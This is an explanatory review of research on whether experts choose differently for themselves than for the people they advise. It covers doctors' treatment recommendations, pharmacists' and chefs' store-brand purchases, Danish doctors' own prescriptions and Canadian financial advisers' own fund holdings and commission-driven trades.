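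Different doctors answered for themselves and for patients, so the results can't show exactly how many would choose differently for a patient than for themselves. At least 13 or 14 in every 100 would, and the number is higher if some would switch in the direction opposite to the overall gap. The gap may include a preference effect as well as the role effect, because doctors may have assumed that patients would mind the side effects less than they themselves would.

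### "What would you do if you were me?"

A patient might hope to avoid this gap by asking the doctor what she would do herself. Mendel, Hamann and colleagues (2010), in *What would you do if you were me, doctor?*, tested this with 515 psychiatrists at a German congress. Some gave an ordinary recommendation, some answered a patient who asked that question, and the rest imagined being ill themselves. They chose between an antidepressant and watchful waiting in a case of depression, and between tablets and a depot (a long-acting injection) in a case of schizophrenia where the patient sometimes forgot to take his medicine.

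| Psychiatrists who chose | For themselves | As an ordinary recommendation | When the patient asked "What would you do if you were me?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The antidepressant | 39.1% | 79.3% | 81.4% |
| The depot | 14.1% | 46.4% | 58.8% |

Psychiatrists gave much the same advice whether or not the patient asked the question. In the schizophrenia case, their advice was even further from what they would choose for themselves when the patient asked, though this could be chance.

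The gaps between psychiatrists' ordinary recommendations and their own choices, 40 and 32 points, are much larger than the ones Ubel and colleagues found, perhaps partly because psychiatrists make these decisions every day and have a standard answer ready. Ubel and colleagues used unfamiliar cases to keep habit and convention from influencing the answers, according to Sleep Review. Mendel and colleagues also suggest that psychiatrists trust themselves more than their patients to come back for treatment if waiting fails. If the psychiatrists are right about their patients, part of the gap is medically justified.

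In *How Doctors Make Decisions For Their Patients*, García-Retamero and Galesic gave 80 general practitioners in Spain and 80 of their patients a choice between a risky and a conservative treatment. All of them chose for themselves and described what had influenced them. One group of doctors also chose for their patients, while another predicted what the patients would choose. The doctors were more conservative for patients than for themselves, which later researchers attribute to fear of legal consequences. In *Doc, what would you do if you were me?*, García-Retamero and Galesic (2012) likewise found that people were more willing to choose a treatment for someone else than for themselves when it could prevent a painful or deadly illness.

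Fear of lawsuits is hard to classify in the five-effect sum. A doctor who might be sued has a personal stake that her patient doesn't share, which is closer to an incentive effect than a role effect. But nobody can sue over an answer to a questionnaire, so the doctors must have carried this caution over from their practices.

Doctors don't always recommend more treatment than they would accept themselves. *Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?* reports a small gap in the usual direction. Surgeons recommended surgery 44.2 percent of the time and chose it for themselves 38.5 percent of the time. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 7 percent of doctors would have accepted an intensive cancer therapy with a 1 percent chance of a benefit, but only 3 percent would have recommended it. Among healthy people without medical training, 10 percent would have accepted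 it and 21 percent would have recommended it.

### Why people choose differently for others

Omission bias is the tendency to accept a larger risk from doing nothing over a smaller risk from acting. It seems to weaken as the decision becomes less personal. In *A matter of perspective*, Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) asked people to imagine a flu with a 10 percent risk of death and a vaccine with a 5 percent risk. According to Patient Care, 48 percent of those imagining themselves as the patient would have the vaccine, while 57 percent of those imagining themselves as a parent would give it to their child. In the two medical roles, 63 percent would advise a patient to have it, and 73 percent would give it to large numbers of patients.

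The German psychiatrists' ratings fit this explanation. On a six-point scale of unpleasantness, they rated the depot 4.3 for themselves and 3.6 for a patient. But when Mendel and colleagues adjusted for such ratings, the odds of choosing the milder treatment were still 5 to 12 times as high for psychiatrists deciding for themselves as for those answering the patient's question. The psychiatrists gave the ratings after choosing, so they may also have been justifying their choice.

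According to social values theory, people may instead choose for others whatever most people would approve of. The theory predicts that the direction of the gap depends on the subject, because most people approve of caution in medicine but may admire a friend who risks asking someone out. The psychiatrists also gave more weight to official guidelines when advising than when choosing for themselves, as someone looking for an acceptable answer would.

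Fear of blame is a related explanation, but it concerns bad outcomes. A psychiatrist who recommends waiting to treat a patient's depression may have to answer for a suicide, but she doesn't have to answer to anyone if she waits to treat her own.

Finally, people may misjudge what others want. If so, asking psychiatrists "What would you do if you were me?" should have helped, since they could then use their own tastes instead of guessing the patient's. It made no difference, though they may have heard the question as an ordinary request for advice. People should also misjudge the tastes of friends and relatives less often than those of strangers, which studies of risky choices can test.

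### Risking other people's money

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies covering 7,576 participants. They included only studies in which people chose for someone else, excluding those about advice. Most of the studies involved money.

They measured each gap as Hedges' g, which is the average choice for others minus the average choice for oneself, divided by the standard deviation of those choices, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means people take more risk for others. The last column converts each g into a percentage, assuming that half of people would take the risk for themselves.

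| Decisions | g | 95% confidence interval | Would take the risk for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.009 | −0.092 to 0.109 | 50% |
| Relationships | 0.571 | 0.296 to 0.847 | 74% |
| Medical | −0.297 | −0.481 to −0.112 | 37% |
| Money, all | 0.036 | −0.095 to 0.167 | 52% |
| Money, only gains possible | 0.163 | −0.003 to 0.328 | 57% |
| Money, only losses possible | −0.264 | −0.507 to −0.022 | 38% |
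| Money, gains and losses possible | −0.020 | −0.202 to 0.162 | 49% |

The overall average is close to zero because people take more risk for others in relationships but less in medicine. Social values theory predicts this reversal, but all the relationship studies used or adapted the same set of scenarios. Weaker emotions when choosing for others could also explain the reversal, if fear of rejection stops people from taking risks in their own relationships. On the same scale, the two gaps between American doctors' choices and recommendations are about −0.35 and −0.32, close to the medical average.

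Comparing gains with losses is a better test of whether emotion or blame matters more. People generally prefer a sure £50 to a coin toss for £100, but would rather risk losing £100 on a coin toss than accept a sure loss of £50. If these tendencies come from emotion, both should be weaker when people choose for others, so they should take more risk with gains and less with losses than they do for themselves. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* derives the opposite prediction from fear of blame, because the person choosing would get credit for a sure gain and blame for a sure loss. The results favour the emotional explanation, though the effect for gains is only marginally significant.

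Individual experiments mostly agree. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, found both patterns when people chose for strangers. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, where the choices affected real recipients, cautious people took more risk for strangers than for themselves and daring people took less. But Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found that people were more cautious with gains for others than for themselves when they had to learn the odds by experience. This effect disappeared when the researchers also described the odds to them.

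Blame still seems to have some influence. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk with others' money than with their own, unless they were held accountable for their choices.

The evidence on misjudged tastes is mixed. In the real-money experiment, cautious and daring people did not change their behaviour when choosing for friends, which is what we would expect if they knew their friends' tastes. In medicine, however, the gap between choices for oneself and for others was −0.26 for friends and relatives and −0.32 for strangers. Batteux and colleagues conclude that people take less medical risk for someone close than for a stranger, because only the first figure is statistically significant. But the estimated gap is larger for strangers, and that estimate is imprecise because it comes from only four results.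 Knowing someone well doesn't appear to make much difference to the gap in medicine.

Researchers disagree about whether people generally take more risk for others than for themselves. In *Decision making for others involving risk*, Polman and Wu (2020) describe studies that found a strong shift towards risk, no shift, or the reverse. The average effect they found, like the one Batteux and colleagues found, was very small at most.

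Batteux and colleagues report no more variation between studies than chance would produce, which is surprising given this history. For the 31 financial studies, their statistic for variation (Q) should be about 30 if the variation is due to chance alone. It was 11.4, and a value that low should occur only about once in a thousand times. Their standard errors are therefore probably too large. One possible cause is that in many studies the same people chose for themselves and for others. This makes a comparison more precise than one between separate groups, and the standard errors may not reflect that. If so, there may be real differences between the studies that the test did not detect.

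Almost all of these financial decisions involved small sums, and participants often stood to win only a few pounds or dollars. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an estate agent decides whether a client should wait for a better offer on a house. Waiting could bring a higher or lower offer than the present one, and in experiments where both gains and losses were possible, people took about the same risk for others as for themselves. This weakly suggests that the role effect explains little of the premium on agents' own houses.

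### Which choice is better for the patient?

Simple arithmetic favours the doctors' recommendations in both of the cases that Ubel and colleagues used. Under either cancer operation, 80 patients recover fully and 16 die. The operations differ only for the remaining four, who die after operation B and live with a complication after operation A. If full health is worth 1, death 0 and life with a complication c, then

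value of operation A = 0.80 + 0.04c

value of operation B = 0.80

Operation A is better as long as c is above zero, meaning that life with a complication is on average better than death. This is hard to dispute, since one of the four complications is a wound infection. The flu case has the same structure: 90 patients are well under either option, and four die without immunoglobulin but are paralysed with it. Immunoglobulin also prevents 15 hospital stays. A doctor who refuses it for herself either would rather die than be paralysed or hasn't thought the choice through.

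Marketplace (2011) quotes Ubel as saying that his patients tell him they would rather be dead than in a wheelchair, and that this is "almost always wrong". If people underestimate how well they would adapt to a disability, a doctor who fears it less when choosing for them may choose better than they would. InSight+ (2011) suggests that doctors who fall ill should ask themselves what they would recommend to a patient.

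However, Ubel and colleagues call the best choice in each case "debatable", according to The Hospitalist's *Physicians Would Choose Different Treatments for Themselves, Patients*. A patient who has thought carefully about paralysis and would still rather risk death isn't making a mistake. In Moyer (2011), *Physicians don't always choose same treatment they'd recommend for patients*, Ubel also warns that a doctor's advice can have its own biases, as when a surgeon leans towards surgery.

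The case for doctors' own choices is stronger in the German survey. Mendel and colleagues picked treatments for which the evidence did not clearly favour either option, so the decision depended mainly on how much a patient disliked each one. About 80 percent of psychiatrists recommended an antidepressant that only 39 percent would have taken. A patient with tastes much like a psychiatrist's would often have got advice that didn't suit him. If the psychiatrist was worried about blame, that advice would have protected her more than him.

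Timothy Quill, who wrote an editorial on the American survey, told Moyer that a doctor who notices a gap between what she would choose for herself and what she recommends should examine her own thinking for bias, and that good advice must account for the patient's values. Accounting for those values is easier for depression, where the patient can try a drug and stop, than for the flu case, where he has to decide how he feels about a wheelchair before he has ever needed one.

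## Pharmacists and chefs buying for themselves

The doctors in these surveys chose treatments they would never have to take, but shopping records show what experts buy with their own money. In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 tablets of its own brand, which had the same active ingredient, dosage and directions. Bronnenberg and colleagues asked whether people who pay the extra $4.30 get something for it or know less than other shoppers.

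They used the records of 125,114 American households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases for the research company Nielsen between 2004 and 2011. They also surveyed many of these households about their occupations and asked them to pick the active ingredients of five brands of headache medicine, such as Advil and Tylenol, from a list of six. The average respondent got 59 percent right, nurses 85 percent, pharmacists 89 percent and doctors 90 percent.

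### Headache tablets

National brands made up 26 percent of the headache tablets that the average household bought, but only about 9 percent where a pharmacist did most of the household's shopping. To estimate how much of this gap comes from knowledge, Bronnenberg and colleagues used an equation much like the one for the Chicago house sales. It adjusts for income, age, family size and similar household characteristics, and compares people who shop at the same chain in the same city and quarter of the year. They compared only tablets with the same active ingredient, form and strength, and only where the chain sold both national and store brands that quarter.

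The table shows how many percentage points more often health workers bought the store brand than similar shoppers outside health care.

| Shoppers compared | Pharmacists and doctors | Other health workers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Only those not currently in paid work | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Only those who knew all five ingredients and thought store brands "just as safe" | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Income can't explain the gap, because pharmacists are well paid and better-off households buy more national brands. General education can't explain it either, since nurses bought more store brands than lawyers, who have more schooling. Pharmacists might get discounts or free samples at work, but the gap was nearly as large among those who no longer had a job.

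Differences in taste are harder to rule out. Health workers chose much the same active ingredients and forms of tablet as everyone else, which suggests that they want similar things from a painkiller. They also don't seem to be unusually thrifty, since pharmacists and doctors chose store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda no more often than other people did.

The last row of the table is the most direct evidence that knowledge matters. Among shoppers who knew the ingredients and trusted store brands, the gap between pharmacists or doctors and everyone else was only 3 points, which could be due to chance. The gap had to shrink somewhat, because these shoppers already bought store brands 87 percent of the time. But it also shrank as a share of the remaining national-brand purchases, from more than half to about a quarter. A weakness of this test is that trusting store brands is partly an opinion,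 which people may adopt because they like to save money.

Bargain hunters may also read labels more carefully, so knowing the ingredients could be a result of buying store brands. Occupation is a useful measure of knowledge because a preference for store brands is unlikely to influence whether someone becomes a pharmacist or chef.

### Salt, sugar and the rest of the shop

Chefs bought store brands for 77 percent of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60 percent for the average household. After making the same adjustments as before, Bronnenberg and colleagues found that national brands' share of these purchases was 12 percentage points lower for chefs than for similar non-chefs.

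It is less clear that knowledge explains this gap, because chefs were also 11 points more likely to buy store-brand headache tablets, though they have no special training in medicine. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that chefs apply some of what they know about food brands to medicine. Chefs may also just like a bargain, but then they should favor store brands of other foods too, and their preference for those was slight. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, chefs were more likely than other people to buy the store brand in 148 and less likely in 93. On average, they were only 2 percent less likely to buy a national brand. Chefs can presumably taste the difference between brands of some foods, such as soup, but not others, such as sugar.

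In 50 health categories, being a pharmacist or doctor cut the chance of buying a national brand by about a quarter on average. The effects of knowledge tended to be larger for medicines than for first aid and eye care, where store brands may be worse. Contact lens solution is the only health product for which Bronnenberg and colleagues found professionals advising patients to buy a national brand because they doubted the quality of store brands.

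### If everyone shopped like a pharmacist

To estimate how much shoppers lose through ignorance, Bronnenberg and colleagues suppose that if a shopper believes a national brand is worth v dollars more than the store brand, its true extra value to that shopper is λ·v dollars. An informed shopper buys the national brand only if this true extra value covers the extra price. If λ is 1, ordinary shoppers value the national brand correctly, and if λ is 0, it has no real advantage over the store brand.

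They choose λ for each product so that the model reproduces the gap between experts and other shoppers. Their average figures for headache tablets give a λ of about one half. So a shopper who thinks a brand is worth $5 more would really get about $2.50 more value from it.

The table shows what the model predicts would happen if everyone became as well informed about headache tablets as a pharmacist or doctor. The last two rows are percentages of the $2.88 billion a year that Americans spent on these tablets.

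| | Today | Everyone informed, same prices | Everyone informed, new prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| National brands' share of tablets | 26% | 12% | 29% |
| Price of national brands, as a multiple of production cost | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Fall in spending | | 13.5% | 15.1% |
| Gain to shoppers | | 3.8% | 15.0% |

At today's prices, shoppers would spend 13.5 percent less but be only 3.8 percent better off, because the model treats experts' remaining purchases of national brands as evidence that these brands have real value. This may overstate the brands' value, since some of those purchases were probably made by an expert's spouse, or on a day when the store brand had sold out. Pharmacists who lived alone bought national brands only 5 percent of the time, although there were just 22 of them. If the brands had no real advantage, shoppers would be wasting the whole difference in price, nearly 30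 percent of their spending on headache tablets.

The gain is much larger in the last column because manufacturers cut their prices when shoppers are less swayed by brand names. This result depends on the strong assumptions that one manufacturer sets the national brand's price in every shop, both brands cost the same to make, every household buys exactly one product, and nobody changes their advertising. Bronnenberg and colleagues call these results "suggestive illustrations".

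For all the health and food products together, they estimate that the average household would gain $7.92 a year from expert knowledge at current prices, or about $0.9 billion nationally. They also calculate that Americans would save $44 billion a year on packaged goods by always choosing the store brand, but that figure doesn't measure ignorance, since even chefs willingly pay more for most branded foods.

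### What the pharmacist tells her customers

The Nielsen records contain no data on clients, so a pharmacist who buys store-brand aspirin for herself but recommends Bayer at work would look the same in them as one who buys the store brand and recommends it to everybody.

If ignorance costs a household $7.92 a year, even the best adviser could save it at most $7.92 a year at today's prices. An adviser who keeps quiet and profits from the household's existing mistakes also can't cost it more than that, but one who talks it into new mistakes could.

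Pharmacies may have a reason to encourage informed customers to buy store brands. In the model, a shop keeps all the profit on its own brand and none on the national one. If all customers were informed, shops would therefore earn extra profits worth about 5 percent of spending on headache tablets at current prices. CVS already tells customers to compare its aspirin with Bayer. If many people still buy Bayer for no good reason, pharmacists' incentives aren't necessarily the cause.

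A proper test would compare each pharmacist's purchases with her recommendations to customers, but data on the recommendations are missing. A survey of 506 doctors comes a little closer. According to GaBI Online's *Physician perceptions of generics substitution*, 49.3 percent preferred to take generic drugs themselves and 53.9 percent would recommend them to relatives. But doctors may treat relatives more like themselves than they would treat patients.

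Doctors don't always correct patients who ask for a brand. In a national American survey, nearly 40 percent said they would sometimes or often prescribe a brand-name drug on request even if a suitable generic existed, according to NEJM Clinician. Generics cost 30 to 80 percent less, and doctors with ties to drug companies seemed more likely to agree to such requests, according to Harvard Gazette's *Push for name-brand drugs* (2013). Some doctors may therefore have had a financial reason to agree, but the figures don't cover what they took when they were ill themselves.

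### What Danish doctors prescribe for themselves

Carrera and Skipper (2017) used Danish prescription records for five classes of drugs to compare the first prescriptions that family doctors wrote for 2.3 million patients with 3,088 first prescriptions for family doctors themselves.

Once a generic version of a drug was on sale in Denmark, doctors and other patients were about equally likely to buy the original brand. This seems to conflict with the American results for aspirin, but Danish rules may lead patients to buy generics, as a pharmacist's knowledge leads her to. Pharmacists must offer the cheapest version, and anyone who insists on the brand pays the whole difference. Denmark also bans advertising of prescription drugs to the public. The result provides little evidence about doctors' advice, because the patient makes this choice at the pharmacy.

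Doctors choose between prescribing an older drug that has a generic version and a newer one still under patent, which cost 4 to 11 times as much. *Single-source vs. off-patent drugs*, an abstract based on the same Danish registry, explains how to interpret differences between the drugs doctors use themselves and those their patients use. If doctors avoid the new drugs themselves, outside incentives are probably leading them to prescribe those drugs to patients. If doctors use the new drugs more than their patients do, they presumably think the new drugs are better.

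The table shows the share of people who started on a patented drug. The doctors' figures are adjusted to what they would be if doctors had the same age, income, health and other recorded characteristics as the rest of the population.

| Type of drug | Other patients | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Statins (for cholesterol) | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Calcium channel blockers (for blood pressure) | 4.0% | 8.6% |
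| Antidepressants | 17% | 21.5% |
| Proton pump inhibitors (for stomach acid) | 31% | 28.8% |
| Antihistamines | 41% | 42.5% |

Doctors chose patented drugs more often for the three long-term treatments, but not for stomach acid or allergies, where the authorities considered the available drugs equivalent. The gap was largest for statins, and some newer statins lower cholesterol more than older ones. Even so, about 90 percent of doctors started on an older statin, as the guidelines recommend.

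Carrera and Skipper could compare what the same doctor chose for herself and for her patients, among doctors who practised alone and wrote their own prescriptions. The studies of births and deaths could not make this comparison. These doctors were 2.2 times as likely as their patients to start on a patented drug for a long-term condition (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 2.8).

Danish doctors had no financial reason to prescribe one drug over another, so this gap is not an ordinary incentive effect. They are supposed to serve the patient and also save the public insurer money. *Do Physicians Follow the Golden Rule?*, a conference abstract on the statin prescriptions, describes a model of this conflict. In simplified form, a doctor prescribes the newer statin when

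w·b > k

where b is the extra health benefit, k is how much she minds the extra public cost, and w is the weight she gives to the person who benefits. For herself, w is 1. If b is 100 and k is 80 (invented figures), she takes the newer drug. If she gives a patient's health a weight of 0.7, the benefit counts for only 70 and the patient gets the older one.

In the later working paper, also titled *Do Physicians Follow the Golden Rule?*, Carrera and Skipper (2025) estimate that doctors value a statin's extra strength significantly more when they will take it themselves. At most 15 percent of the difference comes from doctors choosing a more expensive drug because insurance pays for it. A low w could explain the rest, but so could a preference effect, if doctors care more than their patients about small improvements in cholesterol, or drug companies' marketing, if it has convinced doctors that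 the improvements are larger than they are.

Where doctors do have a financial stake, it can affect what they prescribe. In an experiment in Chinese hospitals, Lu (2014) found that doctors took account of a patient's insurance only if they stood to profit from the prescription. Concern for what patients could afford doesn't explain this, because it should also have led doctors with nothing to gain to prescribe more to insured patients.

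Doctors may also overlook a patient's costs because they don't know the prices. Carrera, Goldman and colleagues (2018), in *Do Physicians Respond to the Costs and Cost-Sensitivity of Their Patients?*, found that differences in American patients' co-payments had little effect on which statin they got. But when the patent on Zocor, a popular statin, expired amid wide publicity, doctors prescribed it much more, especially to patients with lower incomes. Carrera and Skipper report that doctors in Denmark who take statins themselves respond faster when a patent expires. Some patients may therefore miss out on a cheaper drug because their doctor has never had to buy it.

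## Financial advisers and fund managers investing their own money

Many financial advisers earn commissions from mutual fund companies instead of charging their clients directly. The company pays the adviser a commission when a client buys into its fund, and usually a smaller "trailing" commission for every year she stays. The money comes out of the fund's fees, so the adviser has a reason to recommend expensive funds. Australia and the United Kingdom have banned these commissions. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) cites an estimate by the US Council of Economic Advisers that ending conflicted advice would raise the returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year.

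If commissions explain why clients hold expensive funds, advisers should buy cheaper ones for themselves. Linnainmaa and colleagues looked for this difference in records from two Canadian firms from 1999 to 2013, covering more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients. Canadian law required the advisers to deal fairly with clients but not to put clients' interests ahead of their own. Most of the advisers kept savings at the firm they worked for, in accounts their clients could not see.

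### What the advisers bought

A 2018 draft with the same title, by Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, has the most detailed figures. It compares 3,276 advisers who had accounts at their own firm with 488,263 clients.

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of holdings in index funds and other passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average rank of the funds they bought, by last year's return (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
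| Yearly turnover in ordinary accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly turnover in retirement accounts | 31% | 39% |
| Volatility that better diversification would remove | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Yearly fund fee | 2.36% | 2.43% |

The advisers traded more than their clients, were less diversified and paid slightly higher fees (2.44 percent, against 2.35 percent for clients, in the journal version). Other researchers have linked all three to worse results for investors. The advisers were also more likely to buy funds that had done well the previous year. They could have bought index funds, since more than half of the 100 largest Canadian fund families offered one.

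Linnainmaa and colleagues compared each group's returns with those of market indexes with similar risks. After the funds' fees, clients trailed this benchmark by 3.07 percentage points a year and advisers by 3.66. Other charges cost clients another 0.15 points, while advisers got back 0.66 points, mostly as commissions on their own purchases. Both groups therefore trailed by about 3 points a year overall. In the journal version, the difference between them ranges from −0.10 to +0.16 points, depending on the model.

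The 3 percent is a rough figure, with a 95 percent confidence interval for clients, before the other charges, of about 1.3 to 4.8 percent. Fund fees make up most of the 3 percent, and neither group's returns differed significantly from the benchmark before fees.

Advisers effectively paid less than their clients for the same funds, because they kept part of the commissions on their own purchases. If a fund charges 2.43 percent and pays a trailing commission of 1 percent, an adviser who keeps the usual 78 percent of commissions pays about 1.65 percent after this discount. Figures in *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) imply that a lifecycle fund, a ready-made mix of stocks and bonds, costs only about 1 percent. The discount alone therefore doesn't explain why advisers ignored cheap funds.

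### Buying funds for show

An adviser might buy an expensive fund so that he can tell his clients he owns it too, and he could easily make money by doing so. The average adviser had C$112,100 in his own account, so a 3 percent shortfall cost him about C$3,400 a year. He also advised on about C$5 million of clients' money, according to an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015). If his example persuaded all his clients to hold funds with a trailing commission half a percentage point higher, he would earn nearly C$20,000 more a year.

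Linnainmaa and colleagues tested this by looking at how advisers invested after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to persuade. More than 400 advisers in the sample stopped advising, and nearly 90 percent of them kept an account at their old firm. They continued to buy actively managed funds with above-average past returns. Their fees fell by 0.14 percentage points, but only because they moved money into bond funds, and their funds were still as expensive as before relative to others of the same type.

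In the 2018 draft, former advisers traded more than they had while working. In the 2015 draft, which covers a somewhat different sample, they traded slightly less, their fees rose from the 46th to the 53rd percentile, and their share of passive funds rose from 1 to 3.2 percent. Few of them switched to cheap index funds in either draft.

The 2018 draft has further evidence against the idea that advisers choose their own investments to impress clients. Advisers with large personal portfolios invested more like their clients than other advisers did, although having more of their own money at stake should make them less willing to sacrifice it for show. For the habit of buying recent winners, the correlation between adviser and clients rose from 0.11 among advisers whose portfolios were smallest relative to their clients' money to 0.36 among those whose portfolios were largest.

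The average adviser would also have earned 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying his clients' portfolios exactly. About a fifth of advisers' purchases were funds that none of their clients held or bought at the time, and these tended to have higher fees and more avoidable risk than the funds only clients bought. An adviser who only wanted to set an example would have no reason to hold worse investments than his clients did, so the advisers probably believed in the funds they bought.

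### A small gap beside a large loss

Suppose a cheap index fund returns 5 percent a year after fees, an adviser's own account returns 3.2 percent, and his client's account returns 3 percent. These returns are invented, but the difference between adviser and client is close to the one in the 2018 draft. The table shows what $100,000 would grow to at each rate.

| | Yearly return | Value after 20 years |
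|---|---|---|
| Index fund | 5.0% | $265,300 |
| Adviser's own account | 3.2% | $187,800 |
| Client's account | 3.0% | $180,600 |

The self-client gap is about $7,200, but the client lost $84,700 by not buying the index fund. Using the adviser's account as the standard would miss more than 90% of this loss.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *m* be the loss from mistakes that adviser and client share, *c* the client's other losses and *s* the adviser's other losses. Then

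gap = (m + c) − (m + s) = c − s

Subtraction cancels *m*, however large it is, even though *m* is the most important loss to measure here. In the study of births, subtracting one gap from another was useful because it removed the effect of doctors' tastes.

Linnainmaa and colleagues could detect the loss only by using market indexes as a separate benchmark. Comparing advisers with clients then helped explain the loss, since advisers who lose as much as their clients are probably mistaken rather than dishonest. The client's loss still counts as an agency cost even if her adviser was sincere.

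Comparing advisers with each other can reveal some of the mistakes they make both for themselves and for clients, which don't show up in the gap between the two. According to Alpha Architect's *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, a summary of the journal version, clients of the worst-performing tenth of advisers earned 1.7 points a year less than clients of the best-performing tenth. Some of this difference is probably luck, which advisers and clients share because they often own the same funds. Fees are a cleaner measure. Clients of the advisers who paid the highest fees themselves paid 0.26 points more than clients of those who paid the lowest. Comparing advisers can't detect mistakes they all make, such as ignoring index funds.

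Experts other than financial advisers have also shared their customers' mistakes. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), who found that mid-level managers in securitised finance, the business of turning mortgages and other loans into investments, bought property for themselves during the American housing boom of the mid-2000s.

### Sales in the eighty-fourth month

Even if advisers generally believe in what they sell, some of their trades may serve only themselves. In their 2015 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues found an example in back-end load funds, which made up 64 percent of clients' assets. When a client puts C$10,000 into one, the fund company typically pays a commission of C$500 at once and C$50 a year afterwards. The client pays no initial sales charge, but she pays a penalty if she sells within seven years.

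Once the penalty for selling a back-end load fund expires, the adviser can move the client into a front-end load fund, which typically pays a trailing commission of C$100 a year instead of C$50. The chance that a client sold a back-end load fund was normally between 1 and 2 percent a month, but it jumped in month 84, when the penalty ended.

Most clients who sold in month 84 replaced their fund with a very similar one, which did little for them but raised their adviser's pay. Of those who sold that month, 88.5 percent moved into another fund, compared with 70.9 percent in other months, so a smaller share needed the cash. Of those who moved, 87.6 percent chose a fund of the same type, compared with 37.5 percent in other months. Some clients might have been waiting for month 84 to withdraw their money or change their investments, but that would not explain most of the sales.

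Each switch probably did little harm, though it could mean a tax bill or, for the 17.7 percent who went into a new back-end load fund, another seven years of penalties. Linnainmaa and colleagues say in their introduction that these trades leave clients worse off because clients' fees ultimately pay for every commission, but they later acknowledge that a switch need not harm the client directly.

Comparing only which funds advisers and clients own would miss the conflict over sales charges. When an adviser bought the same fund as one of his clients, he chose the version with the same sales charges only 45 percent of the time. The adviser's choice of version is also a poor standard for judging the client's, because a front-end charge is a payment from the client to the adviser, and an adviser who pays it to himself neither gains nor loses.

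### Clients who get their adviser's portfolio

Foerster and colleagues used data from four Canadian firms, including the two that Linnainmaa and colleagues studied, to examine the share of each client's money that advisers put into stocks. Clients' recorded characteristics, such as age, income and risk tolerance, explained only 13 percent of the variation in this share. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32 percent. When the researchers could see the adviser's own portfolio, the share the adviser held in stocks was by far the strongest predictor of the client's share.

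*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017), the version published in *The Journal of Finance*, also reports that advisers strongly influence clients' portfolios but do little to tailor them.

To check whether clients had chosen advisers who already thought as they did, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed clients whose adviser died, retired or left the industry. Most of those who stayed with the firm went as a group to the same new adviser, so they hadn't picked him for his views. Before the change, more than 5 percent of a client's purchases coincided with a purchase by her current adviser, and 1 percent with a purchase by her future one. Afterwards, the overlap with the new adviser rose more than fourfold, so the advisers were influencing what their clients bought.

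Clients may not be well served by a copy of their adviser's portfolio. In the 2015 draft, 42 percent of advisers described their own risk tolerance as high, compared with 12 percent of clients. Suppose an adviser holds 75 percent of his savings in stocks, and a cautious client near retirement would be best off with 40 percent. If he gave her his own portfolio, there would be no gap between their stock allocations, but she would be taking far too much risk. He would serve her better with the 40 percent portfolio, even though it creates a gap of 35 points, all of it a preference effect.

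Having an adviser may still be better than having none. In 2001, new registration rules made advisers scarcer everywhere in Canada except Quebec, so Foerster and colleagues could estimate how people invested without them. They found that an adviser raised the share of a household's savings in risky assets by 30 percentage points. If stocks return 6 points a year more than safe assets, this adds 1.8 points to the household's yearly return. But clients paid 1.7 points more in fees than a lifecycle fund would have charged, so they took more risk for almost no extra return. Without an adviser, many of them would probably have left more money in the bank instead of buying a lifecycle fund, so the 3 percent shortfall overstates what they lost by taking advice.

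### Commissions and what advisers believe

Other evidence suggests that conflicts of interest matter more than the Canadian results alone might imply. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite an audit study by Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar (2012), in which advisers recommended expensive active funds even to clients who already had cheap, well-diversified portfolios. Foerster and colleagues cite Christoffersen, Evans and Musto (2013), who found that brokers were more likely to sell funds that paid them higher commissions. The advisers in the audit may have sincerely believed in active funds, but sincere belief does not as easily explain the brokers' response to commissions.

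Commissions may also affect who stays an adviser. An adviser who keeps 78 percent of a 1 percent trailing commission earns about C$39,000 a year on C$5 million of clients' money. If he puts clients into funds that pay no commission, he has to charge them directly or find another job. Suppose 100 people start as advisers, half of them believers in active funds and half in index funds, and most of the second group soon quit for lack of commissions. Most of those who remain sincerely recommend active funds and own them too. The gap between advisers' own choices and their choices for clients is then zero, even though commissions are the reason so few advisers recommend index funds.

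Linnainmaa and colleagues wrote in a 2016 draft that people who believe in active management are more likely to become advisers. In 2018 they also warned that firms may hire people who will give "sincere, but expensive, advice". They doubted that this happened at the two Canadian firms, which worked with independent advisers and checked little more than their licences. But an adviser had to earn enough to stay in business. Advisers with at most five clients had an 81 percent chance of lasting another year, compared with 99 percent for those with more than 100. Advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than others.

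Commissions could also change an adviser's beliefs after he starts advising. In an experiment in Chen and Gesche's *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, some advisers were offered a bonus for recommending a lottery that only people who enjoy risk should choose. They then chose a lottery for themselves and advised a second client, this time without a bonus. They chose and recommended the risky lottery up to six times as often as advisers who had never been offered a bonus.

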